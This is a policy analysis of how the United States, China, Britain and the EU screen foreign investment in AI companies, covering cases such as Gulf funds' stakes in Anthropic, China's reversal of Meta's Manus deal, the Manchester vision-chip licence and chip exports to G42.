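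MGX, QIA and Humain are not publicly known to have a board seat, an observer seat or a right to technical information at any of the three developers. Anthropic's share structure would limit their influence in any case. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, citing the company's prospectus, reports that a single special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. That share is held by a company whose members are the seven founders. A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the directors. A fund with 2 per cent of Anthropic would have little more than 1 per cent of the votes. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026) reports that Spark Capital, an American firm, was the only venture investor known to have a seat on the board.

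MGX does not always invest passively. Khan (2025), in *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals*, cites a Bloomberg report that MGX was negotiating for a board seat in the American version of TikTok. Its lack of any reported seat at the AI developers therefore looks deliberate, although the reason could be either the CFIUS rules or the developers' refusal to offer one.

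Whether CFIUS reviewed any of these stakes is not public, because the law forbids it to disclose even that a filing exists. The statistics show that investors from the United Arab Emirates made 24 filings in 2025, and eight cases that year involved critical technologies. Qatari investors made only one filing, a declaration, which concerned a critical technologies company. That company may have been Anthropic, but QIA also invests in other technology companies. The figures do not cover the 2026 rounds.

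### The Known Investor Program

President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 called for closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and easier entry for money from allies and partners. It also welcomed passive investment from all foreigners. According to the consultancy magazine ThinkSet, this expressly included sovereign wealth funds that invest in cutting-edge businesses, provided they get no governance rights or access to technical information. The first version of the 2 per cent deal is the kind of investment this policy encourages.

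In May 2025, the Treasury began piloting a fast track, the Known Investor Program, for investors who do want rights. Participants answer a long questionnaire about themselves before they have a deal to file, so that CFIUS can later concentrate on the transaction. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* says the Treasury chose a small group of investors based on geographic spread and how often they file, and keeps their names confidential. CFIUS stresses that the program does not change its jurisdiction or the legal process. An official expects the full program to begin in 2027, according to Fitzgerald's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026).

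The proposed criteria for the CFIUS Known Investor Program, published in February 2026, would admit investors that have filed at least three deals in the previous three years and expect to file another within a year. Mondaq's *Treasury Advances CFIUS Known Investor Program And Requests Public Input* (2026) adds that past breaches of CFIUS rules would disqualify an applicant. Links with "adversary countries" could also disqualify one. Arnold & Porter's *Treasury Department Provides Additional Information & Requests Feedback* (2026) lists these countries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and says CFIUS would examine who owns the investor, where its directors live and where it has factories or laboratories.

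Gulf funds could qualify for CFIUS's fast-track Known Investor Program. Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that the criteria are not formally limited to allied countries, and Emirati investors are among the most frequent filers. They would have difficulty showing enough distance from China, however. A fund that keeps all its stakes passive also has no reason to file, so it never builds up the record it would need for admission, and CFIUS would know least about the investors with the largest passive holdings.

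### Does money without rights matter?

The case for leaving passive stakes alone is quite strong. A passive shareholder gets no access to model weights, source code or research plans. A government that wants these can hack the developer or recruit an employee without owning shares. According to CFIUS, American intelligence agencies judge that foreign governments are "extremely likely" to use a range of methods to collect critical US technologies. Blocking passive investment would not stop them, and would make it harder for American developers to pay for chips and data centres.

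Influence is harder to judge because it need not appear in a share agreement. A developer that has to raise tens of billions of dollars several times in two years has a reason to keep its repeat investors happy. According to Semafor, Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds and later changed its mind. This shows that a need for capital can change a company's policy on foreign investment, but not that any investor has gained a say in what Anthropic builds.

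A passive investor can also have much more contact with a developer than an annual meeting. GIC, Singapore's sovereign fund, owns about 1 per cent of Anthropic. Chris Emanuel, a managing director at GIC, wrote after the listing that the partnership had "grown well beyond the cheque". According to The Business Times, GIC had introduced Anthropic's managers to business leaders around the world, helped it to expand abroad and supported its need for computing infrastructure. None of this is improper, and a developer would welcome it, but it gives an investor regular conversations with senior staff. If one of them let slip something technical, CFIUS would have to learn of the conversation and then establish that the investment had "afforded" the access.

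The worry is greater with MGX because its chairman is also a senior security official of a state that wants American chips and data centres. Its holdings in three rival developers are the kind of pattern that the 2022 order told CFIUS to consider. But CFIUS can consider the pattern only when it reviews a transaction, and if each stake is passive, it has no jurisdiction to review any of them, however many MGX holds.

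Anthropic's listing probably reduces any single fund's leverage over the company. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in one stock market sale, so it can turn down a demanding investor more easily than it could as a private company. Gulf funds can buy more shares on the exchange, but those shares carry the same limited votes as anyone else's.

Some critics doubt that CFIUS would act even where it has jurisdiction. Lawfare's *The CFIUS Review That Will Never Be* discusses the $55 billion purchase of the video game company Electronic Arts by a group that includes Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund and Affinity Partners, the investment firm of the president's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. It argues that Kushner's involvement makes a serious look at the security risks unlikely. However, CFIUS says in its annual report that it formally reviewed, or checked through its procedure for unfiled deals, all 13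 acquisitions by Kuwaiti, Qatari and Saudi investors that it identified for 2025. The files are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough those checks were.

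## China's review of Meta's purchase of Manus

In April 2026 China used its investment screening law to cancel the American company Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that its Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. *The Manus Decision* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls this the first publicly confirmed case of China using its security review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

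### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as market research, using other software and with little supervision. Its parent company is Butterfly Effect. A Chinese disputes lawyer traced its history for the legal directory Chambers. Xiao Hong started a software company in Wuhan before founding Butterfly Effect. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology dates from April 2022, and its engineers developed the early version of Manus. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed in about 2023, and Manus launched in March 2025.

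That spring Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect, and a Benchmark partner joined the board. By the summer the company had moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, closed its Chinese offices and laid off staff there. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the move allowed the company to avoid American limits on investing in Chinese AI. By December the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and reported annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

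On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta and would keep operating from Singapore. The companies never published a price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

### The inquiry and the order

On 8 January 2026 He Yadong, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, said that the ministry would assess the deal with other departments. He named the rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment, according to the translation in *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*, published by the newsletter Geopolitechs. The newsletter also cites a Financial Times report that officials were asking whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore and then sell to Meta.

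In March the authorities called Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that they could not leave the country afterwards. According to Chambers, the Wall Street Journal described this as guidance rather than a formal exit ban. The Commerce Ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. Former Manus employees meanwhile kept working in Meta's Singapore office.

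The office that runs China's foreign investment security review issued the order on 27 April. The office is part of the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top planning agency. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that the office prohibited the investment "in accordance with laws and regulations" and told the parties to cancel the deal. The notice gives no reasons and doesn't name Meta. Meta said the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law".

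The legal ground was national security, since that is what the office reviews, but the office has not published what danger it saw. Only state media and the experts they interviewed have given detailed explanations.

### What the Chinese law requires

The office works under the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021 (Chinese text: China's Ministry of Commerce, *外商投资安全审查办法*, 2020). The foreign investor or the Chinese party must file before carrying out certain investments. In military industries and near military facilities, they must file for a stake of any size. In other listed sectors, they must file only if the investor gains actual control. These sectors include energy, infrastructure, finance, "important" information technology and internet services, and "key technologies". The Measures do not define the last two categories. They also set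 no minimum deal size, as Pekingnology's *Comprehensive guide to China's Dec. 19 foreign investment security review Rules* points out.

An investor has actual control if it:

- holds at least half of the company's equity
- holds less, but has enough votes to influence board or shareholder resolutions significantly
- can significantly influence the company's business decisions, staffing, finances or technology in some other way.

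A passive 2 per cent stake in a Chinese AI company would therefore not normally need a filing. Meta bought all of Manus, so it clearly gained control.

After a filing, the office has 15 working days to decide whether to review the deal and 30 more for a general review. If it still has concerns, it opens a special review of 60 working days, which it can extend without a stated limit. The parties may not close the deal in the meantime. The office can clear the deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. If it prohibits a deal that the parties have already gone ahead with, they must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the investment.

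Under the Measures, a party that refuses to file when told to can be ordered to sell, and gets an entry in the state's credit records that can lead to penalties from other agencies. The Measures have no fine for failing to file, unlike the American rules. The office's decision is final under the Foreign Investment Law, which Chambers reads as ruling out administrative appeal or a lawsuit.

Neither Meta nor Manus filed, according to Shen Ziying, a Chinese lawyer quoted in a commentary summarised in Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*. Under the Measures, when parties close a deal without a required filing, the office must first order them to file, and can order a sale only if they refuse. If they do file, the ordinary review begins. The office hasn't said which of these happened. Chambers assumes that officials and the companies talked before the prohibition, as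 the procedure allows, and could not agree. That is plausible, since almost four months passed between the announcement and the order.

### How a Singapore company came under Chinese law

The Measures apply to investment that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" within China. On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. The known links to China were these:

- Engineers at the Beijing company had developed the early version of the product, and the founders were Chinese.
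- Xiao still held 28 per cent of the Beijing company in early 2025.
- The Beijing company had not disappeared, although a lawyer quoted by the state broadcaster CCTV said that it kept only residual business after the move.

It is less clear whether anyone was still developing Manus in China when Meta bought it. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, citing the New York Times, says that development teams were still in Beijing and Wuhan. According to Manus's own figures, all its employees were elsewhere, and ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) describes offices in those two cities that predate the move. If the teams were still there, China's claim would be fairly ordinary, because Meta would have gained control of an operation in China. If they had left, the claim would depend mostly on the company's past.

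Chinese commentators defend the claim by treating the restructuring and the sale as one transaction. The CCTV lawyer says the founders first moved the staff and technology out of the Beijing company, then sold the relocated business to a foreign buyer. If the sale were treated separately, any founder could avoid review by moving a Chinese company's staff and technology out before selling. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, calls this principle "substance over form" in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

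Chambers finds support for this in the order's reference to the "Manus project", which might mean that officials were reviewing a continuing technology project and not just one company's shares. This reading relies heavily on the word "project". Xinhua's English version refers to "the Manus acquisition project", where "project" means the deal itself.

A more basic difficulty is that the commentators object to technology and people leaving China, while the Measures concern foreign investment coming in. Meta may have indirectly acquired a stake in the Beijing company, which would fit the Measures well, but the office has not said so. Without such a stake, it is hard to identify an enterprise in China that Meta came to control.

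### Why not export controls?

China regulates technology exports under a separate law. Exporters need permission to send abroad any technology listed as restricted in the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, and may not export any listed as prohibited. The Commerce Ministry seemed to have this law in mind in January.

China's export controls might not have covered Manus. Item 96 of the catalogue covers some information-processing technology, but Chambers notes that for speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interaction interfaces, it covers only technology designed specifically for Chinese or the languages of China's minorities. Manus was a general-purpose agent sold mainly overseas. Zhou still considers export control a serious concern because Manus's algorithms and its system for coordinating several models could fall into a controlled category, though he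 doesn't identify one. No authority has publicly found that Manus needed a licence.

An account affiliated with CCTV gave a different reason for using a security review. It argued that export and data rules each cover one element of a transaction, while a security review considers technology, staff and data together. This helps officials, since export-control catalogues do not list a team's skills. But it also means the government could stop the transfer without showing that any particular technology was controlled, which makes it hard for other companies to work out what they may sell.

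### Protecting technology or overreaching?

The case for the order is that the company's value came largely from work done in China. Shen describes three risks: a foreign owner might control important algorithms, the engineers would take their skills with them, and the data might include sensitive information from China. Chambers adds that start-ups use China's data, cheap electricity and relatively inexpensive engineers, then sell themselves to American companies as soon as they succeed. Some Western commentators agreed with the decision, including the Bloomberg columnist Shuli Ren, in *Xi Is Right to Close the Pandora's Box Manus Opened* (2026).

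How much China stood to lose is uncertain. A researcher at an institute under the Commerce Ministry told CCTV that Manus breaks a task into parts and assigns them to different large language models. If so, its technology was mainly the coordinating software, not a frontier model. He also said that later agents had made such systems seem less novel. The talent argument is stronger, because Meta was getting a team that had built a successful product within months. But most of that team had already left China, and the order did not require them to return. The industrial argument explains why Beijing would want to keep such companies, but the Measures authorise a prohibition only on national security grounds.

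Critics of the order say that China reached outside its territory. The United States does this too, through the headquarters test in its chip rules, and it ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Chambers acknowledges that the link was more explicit in TikTok's case, since ByteDance had bought an American company with American users. A company can also apply the headquarters test to itself in advance, and the test would probably have classed Manus as Singaporean in December 2025. China has not published a rule for when a company that has left the country stops being Chinese.

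This uncertainty is the main reason to expect the order to deter people. Duncan Clark, chairman of the consultancy BDA China, said the lesson for founders was "If you start in China, you stay in China." *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) reports alarm among founders and venture capitalists who had hoped that moving to Singapore would keep both governments from intervening. State media replied that companies could still expand and raise money abroad.

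Founders could also draw the opposite lesson from Clark's and leave before they write any code, so that there is no Chinese project to review. China would lose more from that than from a sale like this one. The evidence so far is mostly reactions from the week of the order, which show that investors were surprised but not what they or the founders did next.

### What the parties could undo

A person briefed on China's order told the Financial Times that it was "hard to unwind a done deal", according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The person thought the order was mostly a warning to others and a way to gain leverage before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its products.

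The separation went further than that source expected. Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June, as Lee (2026) reports in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. On 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete data that some of them had generated since 29 December. It gave them until 23 August to make copies. On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than US$500 million, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and the existing investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund joined it. Under30CEO's *AI Agents for Business Get a $500M Vote as Manus Goes Independent* (2026) says that the original investors had bought back Meta's shares, but this is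 a weak source for such an important step.

Meta's reasons for complying aren't public. Chinese officials had no direct power over a share sale between an American company and a Singaporean one. But Xiao and Ji were in China, and an owner has a strong reason to settle if its two most important employees may be unable to travel.

A buyer can undo the transfer of shares and contracts by selling them back. It is harder to confirm that a buyer has given up source code. Meta can delete its copies and promise that none remain, but Chinese officials cannot search its servers the way American officials could inspect MineOne's records after the Cheyenne order. Nobody can take back what Meta's engineers learned. They had months to see how Manus divided up tasks, which approaches had failed and what customers paid for, and they can use that knowledge without copying any code.

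The order did stop Meta's access to the team's later work, which may be worth more than the code as it stood in April because the field changes so quickly. It didn't bring the technology back to China. The law requires the parties to restore the position before the investment, when Manus was an independent company in Singapore with an American investor on its board. The change in investors may matter more to Beijing, since those named in the October round are all Chinese or focus on China. That round also suggests that the order did not ruin Manus, but it is little evidence of whether Americans will still back companies like it.

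### Foreign money in other Chinese AI companies

Reports from around the time of the order suggest that China was also tightening the rules for companies that had stayed in China. According to IBTimes UK, citing Investing, American investment in major Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, now requires government approval. It also reports that regulators were considering limits on "red chip" listings, in which a Chinese business sells shares in Hong Kong through an offshore holding company.

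These accounts are second-hand and may be wrong in their details. If the approval requirement exists as described, it goes well beyond the Measures because it covers small passive stakes as well as purchases of control. American venture funds usually buy minority stakes, so the requirement would affect far more deals than the Manus order. It would also be easier to defend legally than that order, since Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance all have their main operations in China.

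## Britain and the European Union: lists of sensitive technologies

Britain and the European Union try to give investors more warning than China or the United States do. Their laws list sensitive activities in advance, including AI, and a buyer must get permission before acquiring a large enough share of a company engaged in one of them. China's security review covers "key technologies" that its rules do not define, and CFIUS mostly judges deals one at a time.

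### How the British Act works

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 took effect in January 2022. Regulations under the Act name 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including artificial intelligence, advanced robotics, communications and civil nuclear power. They also define which activities count within each area, according to the UK Government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)*.

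A buyer must notify the government before its shares or votes in a company in a listed sector rise above 25 per cent, and again before they rise above 50 per cent or reach 75 per cent. A deal completed without approval is void, and the parties may face civil and criminal penalties, according to Mondaq's *UK National Security and Investment Act Reforms*. This is harsher than the American fine, because the buyer may have paid for shares that it doesn't legally own.

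The duty also applies to British buyers. A London pension fund that buys 30 per cent of a defence supplier has to file just as a fund from Shenzhen does, and officials consider the buyer's nationality only when they assess the risk.

The government can also "call in" a deal that nobody had to notify, which means opening a full security assessment. This power covers every sector and includes purchases of assets and stakes below 25 per cent that give the buyer material influence over a company's policy. For most deals that nobody has notified, the government must act within six months of learning about them and within five years of their completion. A 2 per cent stake with a board observer, which CFIUS could review in an American AI developer, would need no British filing. The government could call it in only if it thought the observer seat gave the investor material influence.

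One minister makes the decision. The government's published statement on the call-in power names three risks that the minister considers:

- **Target risk** concerns what the company or asset does and whether somebody could use it to harm national security.
- **Acquirer risk** concerns the buyer, including its past conduct and its ties to a hostile state.
- **Control risk** concerns how much power the deal gives the buyer.

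Suppose a company making guidance software for drones sells 30 per cent of its shares. The target risk and the control risk are the same whether the buyer is a Canadian pension fund or a Chinese arms manufacturer, but the acquirer risk is very different. If the arms manufacturer took 5 per cent and no board seat, only the control risk would fall.

The British government received a record 1,324 notifications between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 1,135 were compulsory, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Bristows' *NSIA report no 5* reports that officials reviewed 1,220 notified deals in the year and called in 54 of them, plus six that had not been notified. The government issued nine final orders that year, including one prohibition, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). Defence accounted for 58 per cent of the notifications,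 so readers can infer little about AI from these totals.

### Testing the British definition of AI

The regulations define artificial intelligence as "technology enabling the programming or training of a device or software" to perceive environments through data, interpret data by automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions, all to achieve a specific objective.

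Almost any machine-learning product fits that description, so the regulations narrow it by purpose. A company is on the list only if it researches AI, or develops or produces goods, software or technology that use AI, for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security.

The list clearly covers a company that makes face-recognition software and operates in Britain, because its product identifies people. A buyer who wants a 30 per cent stake in the company must file, even if the software only unlocks office doors.

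Chatbot developers are harder to classify. Their models meet the general definition, but answering questions and drafting letters are not among the three purposes. A small company whose chatbot handles complaints for a phone network could reasonably argue that it is not on the list. A large developer is probably on it, because it is likely to sell tools that find weaknesses in software or models that recognise objects in pictures. As written, the regulations seem to reach the most capable AI companies only through such side products, which is odd.

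A retailer that buys a program to forecast demand uses AI without researching, developing or producing it, so it should be off the list. It could be on the list if its own engineers adapt camera software to spot shoplifters, because it would then be developing software that identifies people and events. A buyer might then need the government's approval before taking more than 25 per cent of the company.

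To address this problem, officials proposed in July 2025 to remove companies that use "off the shelf" AI as a tool in their internal processes, and to add companies whose development work creates or improves AI capabilities. The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), its response to the consultation, reports that 25 respondents commented on the AI proposals. Most welcomed them, but some thought the new text would still catch routine business activity. They suggested a threshold based on computing power, or an exemption for companies that license somebody else's AI and do not develop it further.

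In March 2026 the British government promised to exclude from its planned list the use of licensed AI systems, along with certain modifications and tests made during routine deployment. It will concentrate on companies that create or modify AI systems. The list would therefore almost certainly include a developer that trains its own chatbot, whatever the chatbot is for, and leave out most retailers. A company that licenses a model and retrains it on its own data will be harder to classify, since the government has to decide which modifications are routine.

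Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors* says the change should reduce the number of AI notifications. The change needs secondary legislation, which the government said it would put to Parliament later in 2026. In August, Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Government Publishes the Fifth Annual Report* (2026) still described the reforms as expected.

### The Manchester vision chips

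The first deal that Britain prohibited under the Act was a licence rather than a takeover. The University of Manchester had agreed to license its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensing technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology Company. According to the UK Government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022), the agreement would have allowed the Beijing company to use the university's intellectual property to develop, test, manufacture and sell products.

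A conventional camera system sends its images to a separate processor. Alston & Bird's *Sending a signal* (2022) describes SCAMP as a "vision chip" that can replace the traditional chips used in image processing. According to its developers, it performs better and uses less energy. That would be useful in a household robot and in a small drone that has to recognise things quickly on a limited battery.

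On 20 July 2022 the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, prohibited the deal. His reasons, quoted in Bray's *Britain blocks Chinese company's deal*, were that the technology could help to build "defence or technological capabilities" that might threaten British security, and that the risk would arise when the university transferred the intellectual property to the buyer.

A licence falls within the Act because the law covers "qualifying assets" as well as companies. These assets include land, equipment, and ideas, information and techniques with economic value. The Act lists source code, algorithms, designs and software as examples. A buyer gains control of an asset if it can use it, or can use it more than before, so the Act would still have applied if the university had kept ownership of every patent.

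The compulsory filing rules cover only stakes in companies, so the university had no duty to notify. Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) notes that the government received a voluntary notification. In a statement preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news reports, the university said it had referred the agreement itself. Filing helped the university, because otherwise the government could have called in the licence after the Beijing company had the designs.

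The published reasons cover what the technology could do and include nothing specific about the buyer. Bray describes it as a maker of 3D rendering technology for architectural design, multimedia displays and animation. The news report on News Sniffer calls it, with less confidence, a semiconductor company. Neither description suggests a military supplier. The minister may have had intelligence about the company, or he may have thought that any Chinese buyer could pass the designs on. An outsider cannot tell which, though the answer would matter to a university that wants to license a similar chip. The Chinese embassy in London called for "transparency and impartiality" and said there should be no discrimination.

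The timing was better than in the American and Chinese cases. The Jupiter order came five years after the purchase, and Meta had months to learn from Manus's engineers. In Manchester the government acted while the university still held the know-how. The Beijing company could still read the university researchers' published work, but a licence usually also brings design files, help from the engineers and the right to manufacture.

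The same power could apply to an AI model. If a British developer agreed to license its model weights to a foreign company, the government could call in the deal whether or not the company took any shares, because the licence would transfer software that the company could use. In the United States, CFIUS would normally have no power over such a licence, which would fall under export controls.

The government can also vary an order after the minister makes it, as it did with the Manchester order in January 2023 (UK Government, *Acquisition of know-how related to SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensing technology*, 2022).

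### The European rules of 2019

The European Union's first screening law, Regulation 2019/452, set up a system for member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive, to exchange information about foreign investments. If a Chinese company wanted to buy a Dutch firm, Germany could send comments and the Commission could issue an opinion. The Netherlands had to give them "due consideration", but it made the final decision, and the Commission could not block the purchase.

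The main reason is that the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Governments also had different laws, and some had no screening at all. The 2019 regulation did not require governments to introduce screening. It mentioned AI only as one of the technologies that officials could consider when judging a deal.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on the Screening of Foreign Investments in the Union* (2026), which replaces the 2019 law, describes gaps in the earlier system. An investor could buy into a country without screening and gain access to the rest of the single market from there. Some countries' screening laws left out sensitive sectors. The 2019 system also did not cover purchases that foreign companies made through subsidiaries inside the EU, so a Chinese group could avoid it by using its Luxembourg company to buy a French one.

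### The regulation of 2026

Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the revised regulation on 11 December 2025. The Parliament approved it on 19 May 2026 by 508 votes to 64, with 90 abstentions (European Parliament, *Screening of foreign investments in the Union*, 2026). The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted it on 8 June. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 26 June as Regulation 2026/1386, and most of it will apply from 17 January 2028 (Baker McKenzie, *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation*, 2026). Some preparatory provisions have applied since 16 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *New EU Regulation on the screening of foreign investments*, 2026). The 2019 system stays in use until 2028.

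Every member state will have to run a screening system that meets certain minimum rules:

- Investors must get approval before they complete a deal in a listed sector. The list includes military goods, semiconductors, quantum technology, certain AI, strategic raw materials, and systems that run elections.
- The first review may take at most 45 calendar days from a complete filing. A deeper investigation follows if officials need one.
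- If investors complete a listed deal without filing, officials must be able to review it for at least 24 months afterwards. For deals that need no prior approval, they must be able to open a review for at least 15 months.
- Officials must hear the parties before they prohibit a deal or attach conditions, and the parties can challenge the decision in court. In China the equivalent decision is final.

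The regulation now covers purchases made through a foreign investor's EU subsidiary, but not those made purely as a financial investment, with no intention to influence the company. It requires no prior approval for greenfield investments, in which a foreigner sets up a new business instead of buying one. A Chinese company that wants to buy a French AI laboratory could therefore open its own in Paris and hire the researchers without prior approval, unless French law goes further than the EU minimum.

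National governments still make the decisions. The regulation creates "neither a centralized EU-level screening authority nor a single filing system", according to Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026). A government that disagrees with the Commission's opinion can still approve the deal, but it has to explain why. The Commission can also give one opinion on several investments together, for example when one investor buys into a series of companies. The American order of 2022 asked CFIUS to look for the same pattern.

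This may not change much. By December 2025, 26 of the 27 member states had a screening system, and Cyprus was due to follow in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*. It will mainly affect countries whose laws leave out a listed sector or let investors complete a deal before approval. Governments can also go beyond the minimum in scope, thresholds and criteria, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff points out, so an investor will still have to check up to 27 laws.

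For AI, the regulation applies to companies that research or develop technologies specified in its first annex. For semiconductors and quantum technology, it also applies to companies that produce the specified technologies. According to Mondaq, the Commission said that the AI entry follows the definitions in the EU's AI Act and focuses on general-purpose AI that matters for space or defence. The Act defines general-purpose AI as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

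The British and European lists therefore treat the same three companies differently:

| Company | British list in force | Planned British list | EU minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-recognition maker | On the list | Probably on the list | Probably not |
| Chatbot developer that trains its own model | Only if it also works on a listed purpose | Almost certainly on the list | Yes, if the model is relevant to space or defence |
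| Retailer that uses bought-in AI | Normally not | No | No |

The lists reflect different judgements about where the danger lies. The British regulations of 2021 focus on surveillance, robots and hacking. The EU text was written when general-purpose models were the main concern, and it leaves face recognition to national law unless the product falls under another heading, such as military goods. The condition about space or defence may be hard to apply, because a general-purpose model that can plan a holiday can also help to plan a supply convoy. A developer could argue that its model has no particular military relevance, while an official could argue that every such model does.

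### Are the lists predictable?

The best argument for a list is that a buyer can check it before spending money on a deal. A list also prevents officials from inventing a duty to file after the event, a protection Manus's founders did not have.

In the government's consultation, 86 per cent of respondents said they knew how the Act worked and what it required of them. Only 36 people or organisations responded through the online portal, though, and 39 per cent of those were from law firms, which would be expected to know the Act. A better test of understanding may be the number of applications for retrospective approval, which parties need when they have completed a deal without the filing that the law required. There were 42 in 2025-26. That is a small number beside the 1,135 compulsory notifications, but in each case the parties completed a void deal, either without realising it was void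 or hoping that nobody would notice.

The complaint that the lists are too broad is partly right. In 2025-26 officials called in fewer than one in twenty of the notified deals they reviewed, so most buyers filed only to learn that the government had no objection. The government says it clears most deals within 30 working days. A large company can plan around that wait, but it may be serious for a start-up that needs an investor's money to pay next month's salaries. Some new entries are also broad. The data infrastructure list will cover all data centres that a third party operates, and the government declined to exempt minor ones, according to Reed Smith (2026). That probably makes sense for a government that wants to know who owns its computing capacity, but the list will also cover many buildings of no special interest.

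However, a low call-in rate does not prove that the list is badly drawn. Officials often cannot tell whether a deal is harmful until they know who the buyer is, which they learn from the filing. To catch only dangerous deals, they would have to predict the buyers as well as the technologies when drawing up the list.

The lists' age is the more serious problem. Britain's AI entry took effect ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it doesn't mention general-purpose models. The government began asking for evidence about the Act in late 2023, published a review in December 2024, consulted in 2025 and decided what to change in March 2026. Over that period, AI developers released several generations of models. The EU may be slower, since the Commission's first scheduled evaluation, which must consider whether the minimum list needs changing, is due by January 2031.

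Some British respondents suggested a threshold based on computing power, which would be easier to apply than a phrase like "cognitive abilities". But it would go out of date as developers learned to get the same performance from less computing. The government did not include one in its promised changes.

Britain can tolerate an old list because the list decides only who must file. The government can call in any other deal for review, and it used this power to stop the Manchester licence, which did not have to be notified. EU governments will have a similar power over deals outside the compulsory sectors if their national laws cover them. But the more a government relies on this power, the less a buyer can learn from the list. A company may confirm that the list does not cover its deal, complete the purchase, and still have the deal called in four years later.

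## Foreign buyers of advanced AI chips: the Gulf states and China

BIS began requiring licences to export Nvidia's best processors to China in October 2022, and a year later it extended the requirement to dozens of other destinations, including the Gulf states. Exporters rarely doubt that these chips are controlled, so officials have to judge the customer. For a buyer in Abu Dhabi, they mainly ask whether the chips will stay there and who will use them. Chips sold to a buyer in Shanghai are already known to be going to China, so BIS has to decide how much computing power to let China buy.

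### G42 and Microsoft

Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati national security adviser, chairs G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that helped to launch the investor MGX. G42's ties to China made it a difficult customer for American chips. It used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List, and its investment arm had invested in Chinese companies. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House of Representatives committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 itself to the Entity List. A month earlier, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.

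In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies signed a binding agreement, worked out with the American and Emirati governments, on how G42 would protect the technology. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations and to run its own AI services on Microsoft's cloud. Reuters reported that Microsoft could impose financial penalties if G42 broke the terms, and enforce them through arbitration in London.

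Microsoft was therefore policing G42, a customer in which it had a commercial interest. Its staff work with G42 every day, so they are more likely than a visiting official to notice something odd, but Microsoft loses business if it complains.

Chip exports still needed licences despite the investment. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the Emirates under licences from the Biden administration. In September 2025 the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more.

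### The data-centre authorisation of October 2024

Exporters normally apply for a licence for each sale. For large data centres, BIS tried approving the buyer instead, under a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). An approved data centre, called a validated end user, could receive chips from any exporter without individual licences. Data centres in China and other arms-embargoed countries were not eligible.

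The applicant had to disclose a good deal about itself:

- its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any links with governments or armed forces
- its dealings with companies on the Entity List and several sanctions lists
- its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it
- which chips it wanted, why it needed them, and how much computing power each use would take
- its physical security, its rules on staff access, its network design and its cybersecurity plans
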